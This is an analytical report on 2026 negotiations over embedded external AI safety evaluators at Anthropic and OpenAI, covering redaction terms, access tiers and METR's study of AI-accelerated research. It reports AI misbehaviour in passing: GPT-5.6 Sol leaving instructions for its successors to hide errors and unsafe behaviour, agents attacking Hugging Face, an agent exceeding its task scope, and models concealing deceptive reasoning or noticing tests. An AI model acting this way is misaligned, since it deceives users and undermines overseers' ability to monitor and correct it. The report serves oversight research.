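| Evaluators' open letter | Broad access to AI companies | Evaluators control their findings independently | Protection from retaliation |
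| Apollo Research | Intermediate checkpoints, training data, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs | Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results | Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it |
| OpenAI's principles | Scope and access settled before testing | Assessors control their findings; developers may protect sensitive information | Disclosure of methods and conflicts |
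| METR's proposals | Evidence on internal incidents, control of agents and the automation of research | The developer and METR produce evidence and share it with the public | METR takes no payment for evaluations and discloses conflicts it can't remove |

The entries for the letter and for OpenAI follow Reuters' short account of each. The entries for Apollo's independence and control of findings come from the general norms Apollo Research applies to its work.

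GovAI's paper, the letter and OpenAI's principles all leave evaluators in control of their findings. Their more important differences concern what happens when the evaluator needs something the agreement doesn't mention. If the parties settle access before testing and have no procedure for additions, the developer can refuse any later request as it likes. GovAI's presumption in favour of access moves some of that power to the evaluator. The developer would still own its systems, like the tycoon who owns the yacht in Hart and Moore's example, but it would need a reason to refuse access.

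The proposals also define the work differently. Apollo lists kinds of records, so both sides can easily check whether the developer has supplied them, but the list may omit a record that outsiders don't know exists. METR starts with questions, which remain useful when the company changes its software, although the parties may disagree about what evidence they require. A good agreement could state the questions, list the records the evaluator will receive at the start, and, for everything else, give the evaluator the same access as someone in a named role.

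### The private negotiations

In October Reuters reported that the negotiations had been harder than the public statements suggested. Two unnamed people who knew about the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One unnamed person said the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

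The two people said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One of them described two possible safeguards. The company's employees would observe evaluators while they worked, and evaluators embedded at one company couldn't work at another at the same time.

Both companies replied on the record. Anthropic said that "seeking significant control" didn't accurately describe all its discussions with evaluators. It said that in its current talks, evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked and the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information,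 and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

These replies make the unnamed sources more credible on one point, since Anthropic openly claimed a right of approval over new firms' reports. The accounts of Amodei's September pledge mention no exception for new firms. A redaction right would protect Anthropic's secrets from a new firm just as well, although Anthropic had reason to be more careful with an organisation it didn't know. Readers also have less reason to trust a firm without a public record, so its independence matters at least as much as METR's.

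OpenAI's statement could be accurate and still leave the company with considerable control over what evaluators report. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the company's consent. An embedded evaluator learns nearly everything in confidence, so such a clause could give the company something close to a right to approve the whole report.

It isn't clear why Anthropic's position appeared to change in three days, or whether OpenAI's changed. But the pledges had given evaluators some bargaining power, because the companies had promised something that only outsiders could supply, and few outsiders had the necessary skill and reputation. The companies would have been embarrassed to admit that METR and Apollo had both refused their terms. The open letter may also have helped by making it harder for a developer to reject one evaluator's conditions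 and get easier ones from another. This would work only if most credible evaluators kept to the letter, and commercial firms that wanted the business might not.

### Which clauses would meet the developers' concerns

The developers had reason to be cautious, because an embedded evaluator may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or see how engineers solve a problem that a competitor has not yet solved.

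An approval right does little about this, because a researcher can take a secret to another company without publishing anything. Rules about people and equipment are better suited. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, logs of what evaluators open, limits on taking notes out of the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They compare the problem with American patent cases, in which one side's source code stays on secured computers, reviewers take away no copies, and someone logs every inspection. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an embedded evaluator could in some respects be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to leave directly for a competitor.

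Evaluators can also work from samples. According to GovAI's paper, Apollo argues that training material of this kind is commercially sensitive mainly when someone obtains it in bulk. Suppose a developer trains a model on many thousands of practice tasks, and 1% of them accidentally reward cheating. An evaluator who inspects 300 tasks at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. If only 0.1% of the tasks reward cheating, the chance falls to about 26%. Sampling can therefore find common faults without taking much of the developer's data, but it can't reliably rule out rare ones.

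A ban on working for two developers at once could be sensible or very damaging, depending on its wording. If it applies to individuals, METR could send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI and keep their work separate, as it already does with its codenamed projects. If it applies to whole organisations, each developer could prevent one of the few experienced evaluators from working for its competitors, and nobody would then be able to notice when two companies' systems share a weakness.

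An engineer is less likely to admit doubts about a test while a colleague takes notes for management, a drawback of observers that the developers may have underestimated. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and it is impossible to judge who is right without the details. But staff who believed the dismissed employees would probably say less to an embedded evaluator, whatever the contract allowed. A narrower clause could require an observer only when evaluators handle source code or training data, and let them interview staff alone.

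The developers' legal exposure is harder to reduce. After a data breach at Capital One, an American court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. A court could make a similar order for an evaluator's findings, and a right to approve publication would not protect the developer, because courts can demand unpublished documents too. The evaluator can promise to warn the developer of any such demand, if the law allows, and to ask the court to keep the material confidential. The remaining risk falls on companies that let evaluators in, because a competitor that admits none creates no such documents. GovAI's paper accepts that developers will have to bear much of this risk, because an evaluation that could never reveal anything embarrassing would provide little assurance.

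An evaluator's test of a company's security may look like an attack, so the agreement should include a "safe harbour", the company's promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. It should also preserve any legal right evaluators have to report wrongdoing to the authorities.

Staff time is the easiest concern to address. A developer has to vet evaluators, set up their equipment and answer their questions, and tests on live systems can set off false alarms. A standard contract, a single liaison and a label that marks the evaluators' test traffic would save much of this work. Continuous evaluation also avoids repeating the preparations for every visit, though constant observation would use up some of the time saved.

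### When the secret is the evidence of risk

None of these clauses fully resolves the conflict over what a report may contain. An unnamed person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

Training is the clearest example. A model that learns to keep deception out of its written reasoning may look harmless by its final checkpoint. Apollo Research therefore wants to see earlier checkpoints, the tasks the model trained on, and the reward signals, which are the scores used in training to encourage some behaviours and discourage others. These materials also show how the developer made its model, so they would be valuable to a competitor.

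Suppose an evaluator finds that a particular reward signal has taught a model to conceal its plans. The report could state only this conclusion, add a measurement, or describe the reward signal itself. The measurement might be that the model wrote down its plan in 12% of harmful attempts early in training and 1% later, although it made just as many attempts. A competitor would learn little from this, but it would give a sceptical reader some reason to believe the conclusion. A well-drafted redaction clause would remove the description of the reward signal and keep the measurement.

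Published findings can help people judge how far to trust tests of a model without telling a competitor how to train one like it. For example, Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 model stated its awareness of being tested in 2% of cases at one point in its training and in more than 20% later.

The problem is much harder if reporting the measurement would reveal the secret. If the concealment came from a training method unknown to competitors, even a vague account of the cause would reveal that the method exists and that a leading company uses it. Amodei's rule against redacting findings merely because they are unfavourable would not stop Anthropic from removing that account, because Anthropic could truthfully cite commercial sensitivity, which is a permitted reason. An outsider could not tell which reason had mattered more.

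An agreement can limit the damage from redactions. It could require the developer to suggest wording that preserves as much of the evidence as possible, instead of just deleting the passage. It could also put a time limit on the redaction, since a training method may be worth much less to competitors after a year. The evaluator could also say whether the missing evidence would make readers more or less worried, because a note that a redaction is "material" shows only that something important is absent.

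Someone else could also read the full evidence. GovAI's paper suggests giving a government body a largely unredacted report in particularly serious cases. A second evaluator could review the redactions, as METR did for Anthropic's own report in 2025. Either reader could catch a developer using secrecy as an excuse, though the public would still have to rely on that reader's judgement.

That reliance matters because the science of evaluation is still weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to learn much from a test about a model's behaviour in other settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote GovAI's paper, said that widening an evaluation from one model to a system of several agents adds many more sources of variation. Competent evaluators can therefore disagree about the same evidence, and if the developer redacts it, other experts can't tell whether they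 would have reached the same conclusion.

The agreement Apollo signed with OpenAI in November left this problem partly unsolved. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence behind its conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

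## October and November 2026: Anthropic's three tiers of access

During the negotiations over embedded evaluation, Anthropic told Reuters that it treated familiar evaluators differently from new firms. On 15 October 2026 it announced a system based on that distinction. METR received access close to an employee's and the right to publish without approval, while newcomers would start with narrow tasks and need permission to publish.

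Three weeks later, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The study shows what the new terms would need to change, but not how well they work, because it began before the October announcement and followed different terms.

### What each tier allows

NDTV reports that Anthropic is still developing the tiers, which differ in both access and publication rights.

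| Tier | Work and access | Publication | Disputes over redactions | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | No procedure reported | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact | The evaluator may challenge redactions publicly | None |
| Third | Access like an employee's | Similar to the second tier | Similar to the second tier | METR |

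An evaluator becomes free to publish when it moves from the first tier to the second. Moving to the third tier mainly changes what it can see. A second-tier evaluator could therefore publish a harsh report without permission, but would have to base it on what Anthropic had chosen to share.

SecureBio published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the new review. It will therefore decide whether to approve SecureBio's criticism of its work soon before deciding whether to expand SecureBio's access and rights.

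SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, which matters when comparing its review with METR's. A detailed account of what a biological safety test missed could help someone trying to build a weapon, but a right to redact would be enough to deal with that danger. METR reviewed two other parts of the same risk report, on misaligned behaviour and automated research, and published its reviews on 20 October and 5 November.

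Faculty's tier is less clear. Its planned work is much broader than reviewing one chapter, but Anthropic said its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Faculty will presumably start below the third tier. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

### METR's terms

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Amodei had pledged "employee-like" access without specifying which employees Anthropic had in mind.

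UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Encouragement doesn't oblige them to, and some may wait to see what happens to the first colleague who tells METR something embarrassing. On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. NDTV doesn't report whether Anthropic agreed.

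Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. For instance, METR could write that Anthropic had cut a measurement supporting one of METR's main conclusions, and that METR didn't think the cut was necessary. Nobody would rule on the dispute, so METR's objection would have force only if customers, journalists or officials took it seriously. Still, Anthropic would have to consider how a weak reason for a redaction would look.

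Accounts differ on METR's access to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (a model's internal design). NDTV says that METR has no access to them. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier Reuters report, says that Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged information and "certain" details of architecture. Both could be true, since METR might come across such material by accident, which Anthropic could then redact.

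The difference matters because METR can't tell its readers whether a document affects its conclusions if it hasn't read the document. Companies often have lawyers direct their investigations of serious incidents, partly to keep the results privileged. If Anthropic did this, METR might be unable to read the fullest account of an incident, even though incidents are one of the subjects it is allowed to report on.

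Architecture may also matter more than it seems, because evaluators rely heavily on a model's written reasoning, and a new design might let the model do more of its thinking without writing it down. METR would need to know about such a change even if it didn't need any other details of the design.

METR said its report would openly describe the limitations of its work, including those on scope and access. In its account, NDTV doesn't say how long the access will last or on what grounds Anthropic may end it. If Anthropic can end it at will, METR's freedom to publish depends partly on whether the company wants METR to stay.

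### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", although he would rather have them there than not. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures established over decades. He expected METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also designing tests of their own. He wanted Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models became more capable.

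The other two security specialists the magazine quoted were more favourable. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security thought evaluators were more likely to find what a company had overlooked if they could see how it reached its answers. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security hoped the arrangement would become standard. None of the three offered evidence about METR's work in particular, and neither Anthropic nor METR appears to have replied to Krell publicly.

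His objection is strongest if evaluators have to search for problems unaided. Suppose six people can read 5% of the relevant documents, chosen at random, and three of them mention a serious problem. The team has about a 14% chance of reading at least one of those three. Doubling the team would raise this to only about 27%. An engineer who told them where to look would help much more, so the willingness of Anthropic's staff to talk may matter more than the size of the team.

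A lack of money probably isn't keeping the team small, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. People with the right skills may be harder to find, and each additional evaluator would also need vetting and more of the staff's time.

### The prospect of promotion

The tiers use future access as a reward. This can be sensible when a developer doesn't know whether it can trust a new partner. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten new evaluators would carelessly leak a secret, and that a leak would do 1 unit of harm if it came from a narrow review and 50 if it came from someone with employee-level access. If the developer gives every newcomer full access, the expected harm is 5 units per evaluator. If it starts with a narrow review that exposes half of the careless ones, and gives full access only to the evaluators who pass, the expected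 harm falls to about 2.6.

A trial also gives both sides time to learn, as the two computer companies in Mayer and Argyres' study did over successive contracts. METR's access grew this way. It reviewed Anthropic's argument about sabotage in 2025, spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring in March 2026, and was already studying internal research data when Anthropic announced the third tier.

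An approval right adds little to this screening. A redaction right already lets the developer see the evaluator's draft, so it can learn whether the evaluator is careless with secrets. An approval right also protects the developer from a newcomer's embarrassing mistakes, which readers don't want either. But a right to comment would often be enough, particularly if the evaluator had to publish the developer's reply alongside any finding they still disputed.

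The prospect of promotion may also make an evaluator less candid. Suppose promotion is worth 20 to a first-tier evaluator, and a blunt review would reduce its chance of promotion from 80% to 50%. It would then lose 6 on average by being blunt. This is more than the 4.5 in reputation that the evaluator in the earlier example expected to lose by softening a report, so this one would soften. A third-tier evaluator could still lose its place, but it has no further promotion to hope for. The pressure to please Anthropic is therefore likely to be greatest in the first tier, where Anthropic can also stop a report.

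METR's experience is evidence against this worry. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticised the rigour of the argument and Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. It also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access.

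METR was evidently not disqualified for being blunt, but that should give less established evaluators little comfort. Amodei had promised to admit outsiders, and few other organisations could have made that promise as credible as METR could. If SecureBio moved up a tier after publishing an equally critical review, that would be better evidence that Anthropic doesn't penalise criticism.

Anthropic could reduce the pressure by publishing its criteria for promotion and limiting them to matters such as competence, security and the handling of secrets. It could also let the approval right lapse after a fixed period unless the evaluator had broken a confidentiality rule. A new firm would then be released from the approval right without needing a decision from the company it was criticising.

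### How METR studied Anthropic's research

The November study examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and what might slow it down. If AI systems become much better at building their successors, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees compliance with the company's safety policy, said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators that were promised in September and had begun "well before" them, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

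According to METR's summary, quoted by Thezvi, Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, measures of the computing power used in training, and data on how efficiently it trained its models. METR also saw internal staff surveys, records of spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. It interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of subjects agreed beforehand, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

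METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who it believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. They met METR frequently, collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. Without their help, outsiders might have misread the figures. But METR depended on Anthropic for much of the data and some of the analysis, and a larger team might have done more of the analysis itself.

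### What METR found

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one measure. Since October 2025 the index had risen at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's range is wider than this interval, which makes sense because the index is an imperfect measure of how capable the models are.

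METR's estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says these included Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once without a lasting change in its rate.

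METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. By that estimate, if Anthropic really was working at twice its earlier pace, it would have reached only about 1.2 times that pace without AI. METR heard that AI mostly assisted human researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions, but METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon become more important.

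Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat system, users of its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them. It had criticised Anthropic's use of a survey in May for similar reasons.

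Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company as a whole could be speeding up by much less. If half of a project's time went to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for experiments to finish, the project would still take about 54% of its former time. That would make it only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR saw no evidence that a lack of computing power, data or new ideas would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

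The estimates may be too high, because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. They may also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and more automation could speed up research again.

METR's researchers seem to have found more than they expected. According to thezvi, they had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

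### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the public version, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had used. Because of the redactions, METR also could not give more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

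A German version of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's statement on the redactions. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could say whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing secrets.

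McCandlish defended the cuts but accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check. He said explaining exactly what was causing the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the advantages and disadvantages.

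His argument about safety is plausible, since a method that doubled one company's pace could do the same for its competitors. But it applies to almost any useful detail about research, so it is little help in deciding where redactions should stop. METR acknowledged that the report failed to provide "transparency of evidence" and that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

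### Judging the conclusions without the evidence

Readers can judge some of METR's conclusions better than others. METR gives a method, a measure and a range for its estimate that progress has doubled, although readers must trust Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models. The 80% figure is harder to assess because the surveys and interviews are difficult to interpret. Readers can barely judge the conclusion about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted that analysis and METR wasn't confident in the conclusion.

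Thezvi infers from METR's report that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. This may be too simple, because METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Seeing that material might have made some readers less certain.

It is also hard to tell whether METR's finding of rapid acceleration suited Anthropic, so readers can't use the company's interests to decide how far to trust the finding. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public later in November, and investors might welcome evidence that its models were improving quickly. The same evidence supported Amodei's case for slowing the industry down. But it could also lead to demands for regulation, or for Anthropic to take stronger precautions under its own policy.

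The October terms might have produced a more informative report, depending on how Anthropic applies them.

| | Terms of the acceleration study | Terms announced for the third tier |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Data that Anthropic supplied, and about 15 interviews | Internal systems, at roughly the level of the risk assessment teams |
| **What Anthropic may redact** | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined categories |
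| **What METR may say about redactions** | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | Whether it thinks they were justified |
| **Conclusions about risk** | METR could publish its overall conclusions | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings |

If the METR agreement lets Anthropic redact only customer data, privileged information and architecture, much of what Anthropic removed would have had to stay in under those terms, including most of the analysis of bottlenecks. But Amodei's pledge in September also allowed redactions of commercially sensitive information. If the agreement includes that category, Anthropic could make many of the same cuts again, and METR would mainly gain the right to say that it disagreed with them.

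More disclosure would be possible without releasing the evidence. Members of METR's team disagreed with one another, and an agreement could guarantee them the right to publish their individual estimates. Readers would learn more about the uncertainty from five estimates of the acceleration, such as 1.4, 1.6, 2, 2.2 and 2.8, than from a shared answer of "about twice". Independent experts who had read the full report in confidence could add their own estimates. Thezvi went further and wanted Congress to subpoena the report.

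The result may also affect what Anthropic has to do under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy that McCandlish oversees, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report, Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy. METR has seen much of the relevant data, so it will be better placed than other outsiders to say whether it agrees.

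## November 2026: OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, eleven days after METR published its study of Anthropic, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of the four agreements differ considerably. Apollo and Transluce have described theirs publicly, whereas the contract excerpts OpenAI published a year earlier classed an agreement's terms as confidential.

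### What the four will examine

Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for what Apollo calls subversion, in which a model tries to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

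*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that a developer can't safely keep building frontier AI unless it can confidently make four claims. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have never attempted it inside the company, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo will assess these claims at OpenAI and publish two reports, one on the training claim and one on the other three.

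The access suits the task fairly well. Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and examine relevant code, training data, reasoning traces and rewards. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. If all six evaluators work full-time, they will have about 500 working days between them, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated that attack.

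Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a smaller project, which it describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks starting in early December, it will study the alignment tests that OpenAI runs during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Transluce wants to know how well those tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task. It will examine selected tests, many transcripts, and OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It can also run some of its own tests.

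METR's first project concerns misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. METR will set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. METR's second project would test OpenAI's monitoring.

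Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internals to explain its behaviour. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. They may see more of the models' internals than the other three organisations, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will also publish some findings. Zvi Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work on his blog, Thezvi, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

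| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's alignment tests in post-training | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; possibly monitoring as well | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and improving alignment |
| **Access** | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data, rewards and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; unedited reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety cases | Relevant checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | Model internals; otherwise only "deep access" |
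| **Staff contact** | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others | A point of contact; Mother Jones says OpenAI must approve the researchers Transluce can reach | Unclear | Close work with OpenAI's researchers; rules unclear |
| **Redaction** | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear | Unclear |
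| **Publication** | Two reports | One report under Transluce's editorial control, with no results on internal-only models | Unclear | Some findings as the work progresses |
| **Duration** | Four months | Six weeks | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI has signed agreements with all four organisations, but some of the work it announced is still provisional. It "intends" to conduct both METR projects and calls the agreement on monitoring preliminary. Its list of materials for Apollo refers to the first of the project's two stages. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027, but they haven't finalised the details. OpenAI could probably drop the provisional projects without breaching a contract, but it would have to explain why, because it and its partners have announced them.

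### The rules for working inside OpenAI

OpenAI groups its rules under six headings, and the evaluators' accounts describe how several of them work. "Scoping and iteration" covers what an evaluator may examine and how that can change. Apollo has access only for agreed claims, particular models and set periods. If it found worrying behavior in a model outside the agreement, it would need OpenAI's consent to investigate. Transluce may request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

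Apollo and Transluce both have some protection against OpenAI refusing requests for self-serving reasons. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not just because the material might make the company look bad. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce's protection may work better in practice. OpenAI could call nearly any detail of training intellectual property, but readers can see from what Transluce publishes whether OpenAI refused many requests.

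Under the second heading, a secure on-site environment, OpenAI will give Transluce's staff devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace, and will pay for the computing power. This lets OpenAI keep sensitive files on its own equipment, but the evaluators' secrets may end up there too. Transluce can bring its own tests, but it may prefer to withhold its best unpublished questions unless the agreement protects them.

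If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it must first raise the disagreement with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and is meant to oversee safety independently. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if the ordinary route fails. The committee will receive the unredacted findings, so someone other than OpenAI's managers can judge whether a redaction was necessary. However, Transluce does not describe any right to a binding decision on the concerns it raises.

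OpenAI also requires disclosure of conflicts of interest and provides for cooling-off periods, or waits between one role and another. A cooling-off period can protect what an evaluator learned at OpenAI by delaying her move to a company such as Google. It can also protect readers of her evaluation by delaying a move to OpenAI, so that she has less to gain from pleasing a possible employer.

A long wait between developers would be difficult for a small organisation. METR already has six people working at Anthropic. If they had to wait six months before working at OpenAI, METR would need to send other people or postpone the work.

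The last heading pairs publication with "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for reporting a flaw privately and giving the owner time to repair it before making it public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles of 22 September already asked for time to fix findings before publication. This is sensible for a broken monitor, which a company may be able to repair within a day, but less so for a model that has learned to deceive people, because nobody may know how to fix that for months. A fixed limit on the wait would handle both cases, whereas OpenAI could delay the worst findings longest if evaluators had to wait until the problem was fixed.

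Transluce has accepted a stricter limit on findings about internal-only models. It can study at least one such model but can never publish the results. This would keep some of the most important evidence from readers. ITPro notes that OpenAI decided in the autumn not to release its next Astra model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. If Transluce had tested that model under its present terms, it could have told the committee what it found but not the public.

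### Following a remark through the attestation rule

An attestation is a formal statement in which OpenAI confirms something an evaluator learned informally. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor failed for nine days in October and that one team's agents ran unobserved. This matters for the claim that models have never attempted subversion inside the company, because an attempt during those nine days would have raised no alarm.

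Apollo would probably look for the gap in the records first. It might find that the team had no alerts for nine days, request the underlying logs and discover that there were none. Apollo would then have established the failure without relying on the engineer's word, and could publish the finding, subject to OpenAI's right to redact confidential details. The remark would have been valuable mainly because Apollo learned from it where to look.

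If the records were ambiguous or outside the agreed scope, Apollo could ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might investigate and confirm what the engineer said, and Apollo could then report it. The two sides might still argue about the wording. "Monitoring was incomplete for part of October" is accurate, but a reader would learn much more from "one team's agents ran without monitoring for nine days".

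If OpenAI declined, Apollo could not report the failure, but it could say that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how that limited its conclusions. For example, Apollo might write that it couldn't rule out subversion during internal use in October because OpenAI would not attest to information about its monitoring. It is unclear whether Apollo could be this specific, since OpenAI might consider the subject of the missing attestation confidential.

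OpenAI has a fair reason to want such a rule. Engineers misremember things, and a careless remark in a published report could look like an admission by the company. The rule also lets an engineer mention a suspicion without turning it into a public accusation. But it gives OpenAI some control over findings that exist only in people's heads, which are the hardest for an evaluator to confirm.

Readers would learn a little from a refusal. Suppose Apollo requests 100 attestations, of which 70 concern harmless facts, 20 concern unwelcome facts and 10 rest on an engineer's mistake. OpenAI declines all 10 mistaken requests, 10 of the unwelcome ones and, for reasons of secrecy, 7 of the harmless ones. Of the 27 refusals, 10 concern unwelcome facts, so a reader who sees a refusal should raise the probability of bad news from 20% to 37%. A refusal would be more informative if OpenAI had to say whether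 it declined because the claim was wrong or because it was secret.

A request could also reveal who had spoken to Apollo. If only three people on Apollo's list knew about the failed monitor, OpenAI could probably guess which of them had mentioned it. Apollo could reduce this risk by asking several employees about monitoring before it requested the statement, but an engineer with awkward information might not want to rely on Apollo to be that careful.

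### Why contact with staff is contentious

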